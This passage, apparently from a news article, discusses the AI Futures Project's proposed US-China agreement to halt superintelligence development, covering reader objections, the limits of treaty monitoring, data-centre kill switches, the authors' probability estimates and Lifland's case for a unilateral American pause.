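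One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that if researchers can still share ideas freely, somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspections of giant data centres wouldn't catch. The reader would restrict publication instead. Kokotajlo's group is open to tougher limits if governments become willing to adopt them, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

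Monitoring also can't make a government keep its promises. Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it, and a country can leave the agreement openly, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In the same discussion, a reader asked what would happen if both governments knew of an algorithm they could run in secret. For the agreement to hold, each would have to fear superintelligence so much that it refused to build it even when it knew the other could, which requires much more conviction than signing.

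The plan relies mainly on kill switches, which reduce what a country can gain by leaving the agreement. If both sides lost all the data centres built under the agreement, each would be left with roughly the chips it has now, and the United States has about nine times as many as China. China would therefore have a strong reason to stay in the agreement once it had signed, but the same imbalance might make it reluctant to sign. Each government would also have to trust its rival not to use the switches during an unrelated crisis.

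The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse. He doesn't expect a few months to be enough to learn how to control superintelligence, and he isn't sure ten years would be enough.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement with China, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. That pace depends on how fast China can advance without American help, which nobody has measured.
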